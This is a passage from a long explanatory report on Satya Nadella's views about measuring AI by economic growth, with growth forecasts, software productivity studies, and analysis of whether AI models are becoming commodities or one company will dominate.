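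The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work through a task on their own. Developers who adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes to a project), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions for users).

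For agents that work alongside a developer, the effect also shrinks between writing code and releasing it. These agents raised the number of lines of code by 741 per cent, requests to merge code into a project by 65 per cent, and releases by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

They measure how tightly the stages depend on each other with an elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, like extra left shoes without right ones. They estimate it at 0.25. In a simple example with two equally important stages, unlimited AI help at one stage would then raise final output by only 26 per cent if people's work at the other stage stayed the same.

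Even the extra releases may not reach many people. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. It is also observational, so the result may partly reflect people adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. However, the researchers matched developers on earlier activity and found no similar jump in activity when they repeated the test with ordinary coding tools. Their result supports Nadella's preference for judging AI by output, and much of the evidence came from his own company's data.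 It also shows that measuring final output can badly understate how much the technology has changed.

### How much growth do economists expect?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He assumed that companies could profitably hand about 5 per cent of the economy's work to AI within ten years, saving an average of about 15 per cent of the cost of that work. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year.

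AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's estimate with a scenario by another economist, Anton Korinek, with growth of 18 per cent a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But that figure compares ten years of Acemoglu's gains with one year of Korinek's growth. The annual difference is closer to 250-fold.

Acemoglu's method makes its assumptions easy to see and change. For example, if AI took over 20 per cent of all work and saved 30 per cent on it, the gain would be 6 per cent. However, he drew on studies of early chatbots and coding assistants, and he expected AI to struggle with work that depends on context or has no clear test of success, such as diagnosing a patient. His estimate also leaves out AI that speeds up invention, and it is now better read as a forecast about the tools of 2023 than about AI in general.

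Erdil and Besiroglu assume the opposite, that AI can replace human workers in general. In ordinary growth models, a country can invest in more machines but can't build more workers. Each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are too few people to use it. AI that did the work of people would remove this limit. The economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them.

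Their simplest version needs no new inventions. In it, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They calculated that hardware to match an estimate of the human brain's computation cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price the economy would have to save about 20 per cent of its output, which many countries already do.

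The result depends heavily on the cost of each AI worker. At $60,000, the same formula gives a required saving rate of about 53 per cent. The result also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and the $15,000 does not include a robot body for physical work.

Invention would add to the effect. Economists have found that new ideas get harder to discover, so Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate in which doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 per cent. But if the economy could double its AI workers and machines along with its research, output would rise about two and a half times. Each round of investment would then pay for a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They think regulation or shortages of land and energy could prevent it.

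*GATE*, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, also accounts for the cost of automation. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3 per cent. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20 per cent once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. When they added cautious investors, companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research and workers who can't change jobs, growth was still 12 per cent once AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

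GATE's designers don't ask anyone to believe its exact figures. Its standard settings give economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and they can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less. One possible reason is that investors expect obstacles the model leaves out. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists several, including robotics and regulation, and notes that a single imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, makes all the investment decisions.

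Researchers disagree about how strong the bottlenecks are. GATE's standard setting is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6. In the two-stage example, unlimited AI help at one stage would then nearly triple output, compared with a 26 per cent gain at Demirer and colleagues' 0.25. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because one is for stages in making software and the other is for tasks across the economy. Potlogea and Ho also found that much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration, because AI in the model goes on to automate the remaining tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether, and how soon, AI will be able to do the tasks that are now bottlenecks.

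Most economists expect far less growth than these models predict. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists from October 2025 to February 2026. They typically forecast US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, about half a point more than most official and private forecasts. On average, they gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

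AI specialists in the same survey were more optimistic about the rapid scenario, forecasting 5.3 per cent growth by 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. That would just meet Nadella's target for rich countries. In simulations by RAND, an American policy research institute, annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with AI that fully replaces workers than with AI that only assists them. RAND treats this as an upper limit because it assumes that such systems are safe and successfully deployed.

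If the economists' forecasts are right, AI could run companies and outperform people at many tasks while growth stayed well below both of Nadella's targets. By his measure, AI would then have made little progress, which would be an odd conclusion. The economists may also be too cautious, because they have no data on an economy with that much capable labour.

### US growth and productivity in 2026

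The US economy grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) first put growth at 3.4 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter. These annual rates project one quarter's pace over a full year. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the estimate had risen to 4.3 per cent by 25 November. Growth had been only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so a single quarter is poor evidence of a trend.

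AI contributed to the increase, but largely because companies were building it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, according to the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre later proves useful. Part of the money was spent on imported chips, which don't count as US output. Consumer spending also grew, at 3.8 per cent, and an economist whom Rainey quotes said that AI was "not the only thing driving economic growth".

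Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better sign of whether people are benefiting from using AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter. Since the end of 2019, US productivity has grown at 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT. Even with the improvement, the United States is a long way from growth of 5 per cent.

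### How well does the measure work?

Growth is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score because no AI company produces the national accounts, and OpenAI can't raise GDP by changing a test's settings. Nadella's measure also covers every step from a capable model to something people want to buy, and Demirer and colleagues found large losses across those steps.

Hype can still distort this measure, because companies that spend heavily on exaggerated expectations raise GDP while they do it. That is awkward for Nadella, who warned in the same answer that growth "can't just be supply-side". His defence would have to rest on how high his target is. A construction boom can add a percentage point or two to growth for a few years, but it can't keep the world economy growing at 10 per cent unless people make good use of what it builds.

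The high target also makes it easier to identify AI as the cause of growth. When growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the cause might be AI, immigration, interest rates or a recovery from a bad year. The third-quarter revision of 0.9 points was larger than the half point by which economists' forecasts exceed the usual ones. But if the whole world grew at 10 per cent for a decade, it would be hard to name a cause other than AI. Growth can therefore confirm a transformation, but it is nearly useless for detecting the modest effects that most economists expect.

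A more serious weakness is that growth is a late sign. By the time it reaches 10 per cent, most businesses and workers will already know that AI has transformed the economy, so it makes sense to watch earlier signs as well. AI Frontiers suggests tracking wages in different occupations, the depth of AI use in regulated industries such as health care, and the number of patents per dollar of research. Demirer and colleagues' count of software releases is another early sign. None of these is as simple as a single growth rate, but they can change much sooner.

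Economic growth works worst as a measure of danger. A model that could help someone break into a power company's computers might add nothing to GDP before an attack, and repairs afterwards would count as output. Nadella would reply, as with a runaway takeoff, that the courts would step in first. He told Patel that nobody can deploy an AI system today unless a person accepts liability for it.

Liability should restrain companies that have assets to lose. It does much less to restrain criminals and hostile states, which Nadella acknowledged exist, and it usually applies after the harm is done. People who want to know whether a model is dangerous have to test it before its release, and that requires benchmarks, despite the faults Nadella sees in them.

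Growth also doesn't measure who benefits. The world could reach 10 per cent growth with most of the gains going to thousands of companies that use AI, or to the one company that owns the best model. Nadella predicted that "the winners are going to be the broader industry" that uses AI, not the technology companies. Output can also rise while workers' share of it falls. In the US, that share fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune, though AI is not necessarily the cause.

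## Why does Nadella expect many models and no single winner?

Nadella predicts that most of the gains from AI will go to the industries that use it, but this depends on competition among the companies that make it. If one company had the only model worth using, it could charge customers nearly everything the model was worth to them. In his two interviews with Patel in 2025, Nadella gave several reasons for not expecting this, most of them from markets where he had already competed. He also described conditions under which he would be wrong.

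### Four layers of the business

Nadella treats AI as a stack of businesses, each of which depends on the one below. For example, in an assistant that checks contracts for a law firm, a data centre supplies the computing power and a model reads the contracts. The scaffolding is the software around the model that fetches the firm's earlier contracts, keeps a record of the work and stops the assistant from emailing a client without permission. The application is the program the lawyer sees.

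He was most confident about data centres. In February he told Patel that if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner". Under that rule, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, perhaps ten. AI agents need storage and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and a cloud company can sell all three.

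Nadella said that above the data centres, "it becomes a little fuzzy". He didn't expect a winner-take-all model, and he thought different companies would win in different categories of business software. By November he was also arguing that a company with the customer's data and the scaffolding (the software that puts a model to work on that data) can swap the underlying model or train its own.

Nadella also thinks the layers limit each other. A model company that sells access to developers needs them to make money from what they build. He told Patel that if the company tries to own every kind of application, it will lose its business of selling to developers. The layers are less separate in practice, since Anthropic sells both models and office products.

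### What the cloud market shows about buyers

Nadella concluded from selling server software against Oracle and IBM that corporate buyers "will not tolerate winner-take-all". He says this is how he knew investors were wrong when they told him Amazon had already won the cloud. Buyers want a second supplier because it gives them leverage when they renew a contract with the first, and an alternative if the first has an outage.

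Some of Microsoft's own customers were already using models from more than one company. Fortune (2024) describes Nadella meeting a Malaysian agricultural technology company that had come to show how it used Microsoft's technology. He learned, with some surprise, that the company used Meta's Llama as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Amazon did not take the whole cloud market either. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, puts its share at about 28 per cent, with Microsoft at 21, Google at 14 and Oracle at 4. The British market is more concentrated, with Amazon and Microsoft each holding 30 to 40 per cent of cloud spending, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025).

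Having several suppliers doesn't guarantee much competition, though. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services "is not working well". Its later *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* lists obstacles to leaving a provider, including charges for moving data out, poor compatibility and the licensing of Microsoft's software. Some large organisations use several clouds, but switching is still relatively rare, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

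The cloud example therefore supports the claim that AI will have more than one winner, but not necessarily many. Nadella told Patel he likes a big market that can accommodate "a couple of winners", provided that Microsoft is one of them. His prediction would be correct even if two or three companies dominated the market for AI models, and customers could still pay a lot.

Nadella has also misjudged a market before. In the February interview he recalled that Microsoft adapted to the web quite well but missed search. It had assumed that the web was "all about being distributed", so it didn't expect the company that organised it to make the most profit. He concluded that predicting where the money will go is harder than predicting the technology, which is a reason for caution about his forecast for AI.

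### Open models and governments

Nadella learned from Windows that a closed operating system eventually gets an open-source alternative, and he expects the same of models. An open-weight model limits prices because any capable cloud company can run it, so the supplier of a closed model can charge extra only for what its model does better. In November he predicted that there would always be a "fairly capable" open model.

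How much this helps depends on the size of the gap between open and closed models. A fairly capable open model is enough to keep down the price of summarising meetings. It does nothing for a customer who wants AI to run a month-long engineering project if only one closed model can do it. Open models are also expensive to train, unlike much open-source software, which people can write a piece at a time. Their supply depends on companies or governments willing to pay for the training and then publish the model.

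Nadella thinks governments will keep that supply going. In February he said that if AI was as powerful as people claimed, states would not sit and wait while private companies took over. In November he said a country can safely spread the best foreign model through its economy only if it can later move its data to another, so it will want several models, including an open one.

Patel suggested computer chips as a counterexample. Many countries would like to make their own, but they buy from TSMC in Taiwan because its chips are better. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and took part in the interview, added that cars and refrigerators everywhere depend on Taiwanese chips and called sovereignty "a bit of a scam". Nadella replied that governments had only recently learned to value resilience and would now build up their own supply, though slowly. That may be true, but one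 supplier still kept its lead for years in a product every government considered important. A government might even welcome a single winner if the company were from its own country.

### Are models like databases?

Nadella's favourite analogy for models in November was the database. He said people have always asked whether one database could serve for everything, and companies still use several kinds. They have good technical reasons, since designing a database for one job can make it worse at another. A bank's ledger must record every payment exactly and in order, even if this takes a little longer, while a shop's search page must show results at once, even if the stock count is a minute old.

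Models have some of the same trade-offs. A small model is better for completing a line of code as someone types, because a very large one is slow and expensive. This is a reason to have many sizes of model, but one company could sell them all. Improvements in a general model also tend to help with many subjects at once, whereas a faster search database doesn't improve the bank's ledger.

In June 2026 Nadella told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that he had first thought of models as simple services with no memory, then as databases, but "they're really more than that". He now prefers to talk about machines that learn. The difference matters because a database keeps each customer's records separate, while a model that learns from its customers could use what it learned from one to serve another.

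### What happens when a model costs too much

In November, Nadella described "auto", a setting that chooses a model for each request in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. He said that if a model company charges too much, the builder of a tool like this will replace that company's model.

In an invented example, an AI product handles a million tasks a month using two models, one that costs $0.10 a task and one that costs $0.01. The cheaper model does 800,000 easy tasks just as well. On 150,000 medium tasks, it makes mistakes that cost an average of $0.12 a task to correct. On 50,000 hard tasks, it fails, and each failure costs $2. The product sends each task to whichever model costs less, including the cost of mistakes.

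| Price of costly model | Tasks it receives | Its monthly sales | Product's total cost, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, no routing | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $0.10 | 200,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| $0.20 | 50,000 | $10,000 | $37,500 |
| $2.00 | 50,000 | $100,000 | $127,500 |

Routing takes away 80 per cent of the expensive supplier's sales, although its model is as good as before and its price hasn't changed. If the supplier then doubles its price, the medium tasks also go to the cheap model and the supplier's remaining sales halve. This is the loss of pricing power that Nadella has in mind.

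The last row shows the limit of his argument. Routing protects buyers on routine work, but the hard tasks are worth so much that the supplier can charge $2 for each and earn as much as it did from the whole million. A cheap model can't do those tasks, so buyers need competition between advanced models. If a rival does the hard tasks for $0.10 each, the product will send them there.

Nadella gave Thompson an example of the routine kind, an agent for the American farm cooperative Land O'Lakes that Microsoft had just featured at its conference. The agent used a model with 5 billion parameters to do a job previously done with one of 500 billion. "Why would I not use that?" he asked. The agent was a demonstration at Microsoft's own event, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary company's work a small model could take over.

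Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, went further and replaced its suppliers' models with its own Composer 2, released in March 2026. It had depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for models while competing with both for programmers. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About a quarter of the computing behind the finished model went into that base.

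Cursor trained the base model further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the second stage used a simulation of the tools and scaffolding the model would work in. Nadella had described nearly the same approach four months earlier, when he said that a tool builder could take an open model and improve it with its own data.

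According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source*, Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with $5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, compared with 58.2 for Opus and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, although a company's own test is likely to suit its own model.

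Cursor has adapted other people's models, but it says it is now training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing. If good models were as easy to replace as Nadella suggests, Cursor would have less reason to train its own.

GitHub Copilot's history is also awkward for his argument. It had the scaffolding, the programmers and an early lead, but Dylan Patel estimated that its share of the market for coding agents fell from well over half to under a quarter in a year. Nadella replied that this market would be much bigger than any in which Microsoft had once held a high share, and had room for several winners. But when Thompson asked what had gone wrong, he credited a competitor, saying "Anthropic showed up with a model." Despite its established scaffolding, Copilot lost ground to a better model combined with a new way of using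 it.

Thompson also thought models and their scaffolding were becoming harder to separate. He had understood that Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant for longer office tasks, worked only with Anthropic's models. Nadella said it could use any model and that his own copy mostly used OpenAI's. Thompson checked after the interview and found that Microsoft's documentation still mentioned only Anthropic.

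### The winner's curse

Nadella believes that a model company can do brilliant work and still fail to profit from it. It may have a "winner's curse", he told Patel, because its innovation is "one copy away from that being commoditized". He meant that a company with good data could train a comparable open model to do the same job, not that someone would steal the original model.

The term comes from auctions, where it has a different meaning. Suppose five oil companies bid for drilling rights worth $100 million to any of them. Nobody knows the true value, and the companies' geologists estimate $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The average estimate is right, but if each company bids $5 million below its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins at $115 million and loses $15 million. Winning is a sign of having guessed too high, so a sensible bidder bids less.

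In Nadella's version, the winner can lose money without having overestimated anything. For example, a company might spend $5 billion on a model that is worth $20 billion to its customers. If a rival offers something nearly as good six months later at little more than running cost, the first company may earn only $2 billion before prices collapse. Customers would keep most of the model's value. Economists call this a problem of appropriability, meaning how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep.

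The remedies also differ. An oil company can protect itself by bidding less, but a model company that spends less may end up with a worse model. It needs a way to keep customers after rivals catch up, such as a popular product or a faster pace of invention. The original curse could still affect AI companies, because those that spend the most on the race to AGI are likely to be those with the highest estimates of its value.

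Nadella admitted that "the argument can be made both ways", and Dylan Patel gave him a reason to doubt his own view. Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin on its models, the share of sales left after the cost of running them, had risen from well below 40 per cent to over 60 per cent during 2025, while more open Chinese models were appearing. Nadella didn't dispute the figures. He agreed that just wrapping a product around someone else's model had probably failed as a business, then described how deeply Microsoft was building models into Excel.

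### Commodities, and whose product becomes one

Nadella had been blunter in March 2025, when he said on a podcast that "the models are getting commoditized". He called OpenAI "a product company that happens to have fantastic models" and said lasting success would come from products and the full system beneath them. The Decoder quoted the podcast, and Russell (2025) summarised it on 9 March in *AI Revolution*.

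A month earlier he had told Patel that "At scale, nothing is commodity." Patel had pointed out that people could once have dismissed the cloud as "a chip and a box", yet Microsoft and others had made it very profitable. Nadella agreed, and said that running computers in more than 60 regions of the world takes knowledge that few companies have. His only real question, he said, was whether there would be one winner.

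But training and running the largest models also takes rare knowledge, so by the same reasoning they may not become commodities either. Nadella's experience with Azure supports his prediction that no single company will win, but not his claim that models will be cheap and interchangeable.

Sofi offers a commercial explanation for why Nadella calls models, but not clouds, a commodity. A company gains when the products its customers buy alongside its own get cheaper. Microsoft once licensed its MS-DOS operating system to any computer maker that wanted it. The makers competed on price until their machines were nearly interchangeable, and Microsoft kept the profits on the software. If models become cheap in the same way, customers will have more to spend on the cloud services and tools that Microsoft sells with them.

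### When he would expect a single winner

Nadella accepts that some consumer markets may have one winner. His example was ChatGPT, which had used its early start to stay near the top of the app charts. He also told Patel in November that if one model was better than all others "with massive distance, yes, that's a winner-take-all". He didn't say how large that distance would have to be. In the invented example, a company whose model was only slightly better overall could raise prices if its model could do the 50,000 hard tasks and no rival's could.

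His last exception is a single model that is more widely deployed than any other, sees all the data and learns from it continuously. He said that would be "game set match and you shut shop", in reply to Patel's most serious objection.

Today's models mostly learn before their release. Patel asked Nadella to imagine one that learns on the job, as people do. A new accountant has to relearn much of what an experienced one knows, but copies of a model could combine what they learn. If 100,000 copies each worked for a year, the shared model would have 100,000 years of experience, across every occupation where it had customers. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes agents that do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", an idea Patel credits to the researcher Beren Millidge.

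This would weaken nearly every part of Nadella's argument. A company that insisted on a second supplier would get a capable model with less experience. An open model could match the leader's general ability but not its experience, most of which would never be public. Specialised models would have less to offer, because the leader would have worked in their specialities too. A tool builder that let the model learn from its data would help the model company replace it.

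Patel objected in February that an AI able to do AI research would entrench its maker's lead. This could happen even without customers, and it could turn a modest lead into Nadella's "massive distance". If the leader is six months ahead when this begins, and its research then goes twice as fast as everyone else's, a year later it will have done two years' work to its rivals' one. Its lead will have grown from six months to eighteen, measured at the old pace.

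### Does his reply hold up?

Nadella expects some advantage from continual learning, but he doubts that one model will get it in every domain, country and market segment at once. He said the possibilities are too varied, and that in coding, for example, companies were using more models every day.

Data rules and customers' interests partly support Nadella's expectation. The European Union restricts where companies may process data, and Microsoft had to create a European boundary for its services. Such rules make it harder for a company to combine what its models learn around the world, although a country could let a foreign company run its model locally. Customers can also refuse to let a model learn from them. A bank has little reason to let a model learn its trading methods if its competitors rent the same model, but it might agree in return for a much better model, particularly if its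 competitors had already done so. By June 2026 Nadella was urging firms to keep what they learn from AI under their own control, which suggests that he no longer assumed they would refuse.

Diminishing returns also support his case. A model learns much more from its first thousand invoices than from its second thousand, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's experience might do routine bookkeeping just as well. Extra experience helps most where rare cases matter, such as diagnosing unusual diseases or finding obscure software faults. That makes separate winners in some fields more likely than one winner in all of them.

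The reply is much weaker against automated research. AI research is only one domain, but a company that got far enough ahead in it could improve its model for all the others. In February Nadella mainly answered that any model would need a hyperscaler's storage and computing. That would guarantee business for the hyperscalers, but one model company could still be their only important customer. He has also predicted that the largest model companies will build their own infrastructure.

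His evidence from coding has a similar problem. It comes from competition among models that don't yet learn continually, so it doesn't show how models that do would compete. Patel complained in the November interview that Nadella was "imagining models like they exist today". Other critics have said that Nadella doesn't address AGI as its proponents mean it, because when Patel asked about a system that could learn any job, Nadella soon returned to databases and data centres.

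The criticism is partly fair. Nadella did say that such a system would end the contest. He also described a future in which companies give fully autonomous agents their own computers, identities and storage, and Microsoft charges for each agent. But he assumed that those agents would still need Microsoft's kind of software. Dylan Patel noted that model companies were already training AI to move customers off old systems, for instance by turning Excel sheets into proper databases. Nadella welcomed this because databases are good business for a cloud company. He also conceded that a model company might generate all of an agent's software as needed.

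Nadella is also hedging against a surprise. He told Patel that a data centre designed for one model is "one tweak away" from being wrong, so Microsoft builds for several families of model. Albergotti (2025), in *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0*, called the interview the best case he had heard that spending on AI data centres might be sustainable, barring an overnight leap in capability. Flexible data centres would protect Microsoft if the leading model changed, but they wouldn't help much if the company behind the leading model no longer needed Microsoft.

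Patel himself doesn't expect a runaway winner. In his December essay he agrees that continual learning would be "game set match" if someone solved it completely and without warning, but he expects it to arrive in stages, with another five to ten years before it reaches human level. The company that made the first advance would release it, and others would work out how it was done and soon have something similar. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as data from chatbot users, had not stopped competition from getting fiercer. He suspects that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies have helped rivals catch up.

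A commenter on Patel's essay asked whether this would last once AI was as good at research as the median human researcher. The commenter argued that progress so far has come largely from data that everyone could get. Discoveries made by an AI could stay inside the company that owned it, because the AI would not leave for a competitor or talk about its work at parties. Rivals could still study the finished products, but they would have to copy each advance before the leader made the next one.

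## Have AI models become a commodity?

In March 2025 Nadella said that AI models were becoming commodities. Test scores, prices and company accounts should show by now whether he was right or whether one company is pulling away from the rest.

| | If models are a commodity | If one company is winning |
|---|---|---|
| The lead | Changes often and brings little reward | Stays with one company and grows |
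| Open-weight models | Satisfy nearly every buyer | Fall further and further behind |
| Prices | Drop towards the cost of running a model | Stay high at the leader |
| Buyers | Use whichever model is cheapest | Gather at one supplier |
| Profit margins | Shrink for everybody | Grow for one company |

Much of the best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's comparisons of models' abilities and from the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed this preliminary document on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares, and may still change it.

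### How long does a leading model stay ahead?

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one faulty test is less likely to distort the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

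Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0.3 points higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier. Epoch AI gives a range of 151 to 161 for GPT-5.2's score, so the two models were effectively level. The lead can also pass between two models from the same company, as it did when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks. So the lead may have passed between companies fewer than 17 times.

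OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and claims another lead. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company reports that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. The comparison isn't exact, because Fable's published result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model.

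Short leads and near-ties are good evidence that no company has won yet. They are weaker evidence that models have become a commodity, because the contest is mainly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and three companies that keep overtaking each other can still charge far more than it costs to run their models.

### How far behind are open models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

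For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was already on sale and scored 157.7.

The four-month figure may be too low. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain about as large as the average gap. An index built from benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models trained with those benchmarks in mind.

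Even if open models lag by only four months, companies have time to earn money from closed ones. A company that releases a clearly better model every six months would have no open rival for the first four months after each release. If it released one every four months, its newest model would never have an open rival.

Anthropic's sales suggest that most of the money from AI models is made while they are new. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for newer models, even though open models offer last spring's capabilities cheaply.

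Nadella predicted that there would always be a fairly capable open model, and so far there has been. In 2026, open models still trail the leading closed models, but not by much.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Model companies charge developers by the token, and charge more for the text a model generates than for the text sent to it. The price for a given level of performance has fallen sharply. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the same amount of text at the same quality cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026. That is a fall of 97 per cent, or roughly a factor of seven each year.

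A company can still charge a high price for its best model while the price of older capabilities collapses. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens in March 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 20 per cent less than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the input price is more than three times that of GPT-5.4. Astra is a more expensive class of model, so this isn't a price rise for the same product.

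The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Many models now write out long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it. Suppose an older model costs $40 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, for a total of 8 cents. If a newer model costs only $10 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, the answer costs 20 cents, which is 2.5 times as much even though the price per token is 75% lower.

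Agents add a second complication because they reread their history at every step. An agent that works in 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens each time produces a history of 100,000 tokens, but it reads about 2.55 million tokens in total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, that would cost $20.40.

Suppliers reduce this cost through caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60 per cent, to 40 cents per million tokens. The following figures cover only input and assume that the cache works perfectly.

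| 50-step task | New text | Reread text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $2.45 | $3.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.80 | $0.98 | $1.78 |

The input cost for this task falls by nearly half, though the advertised input price fell by only a fifth, so someone comparing price lists would miss most of the saving.

Using a model also costs less when it needs fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A 20 per cent price cut alone can't explain that. Without cheaper caching, the new model would have to use less than 42 per cent as many tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of the saving came from lower token use and how much from cheaper caching.

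Anthropic similarly puts the cost per task of Claude Opus 5.5 about 40 per cent below that of Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September, so the rest of the saving implies that the new model uses about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work. Anthropic attributes the lower cost to both price and efficiency, and says it preserved its margins.

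Both companies are describing their own products, on work they chose. If they are roughly right, tasks of a given difficulty are also getting much cheaper. OpenAI is undercutting its own best model, at least for some kinds of work. Its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, reportedly outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost, only 11 weeks after Astra's release. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Sol came within half a point of the new Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

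A company's total AI bill can rise even if prices fall. A company that once paid for a meeting summary may now pay for an agent that runs overnight. Sofi notes that some companies have asked staff to use less AI because of the cost. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending if use keeps growing at its current rate.

Prices also depend on supply. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and a shortage lets suppliers charge more. Prices support the commodity view better than the other tests do, but only for abilities that several suppliers already offer.

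### Do buyers switch?

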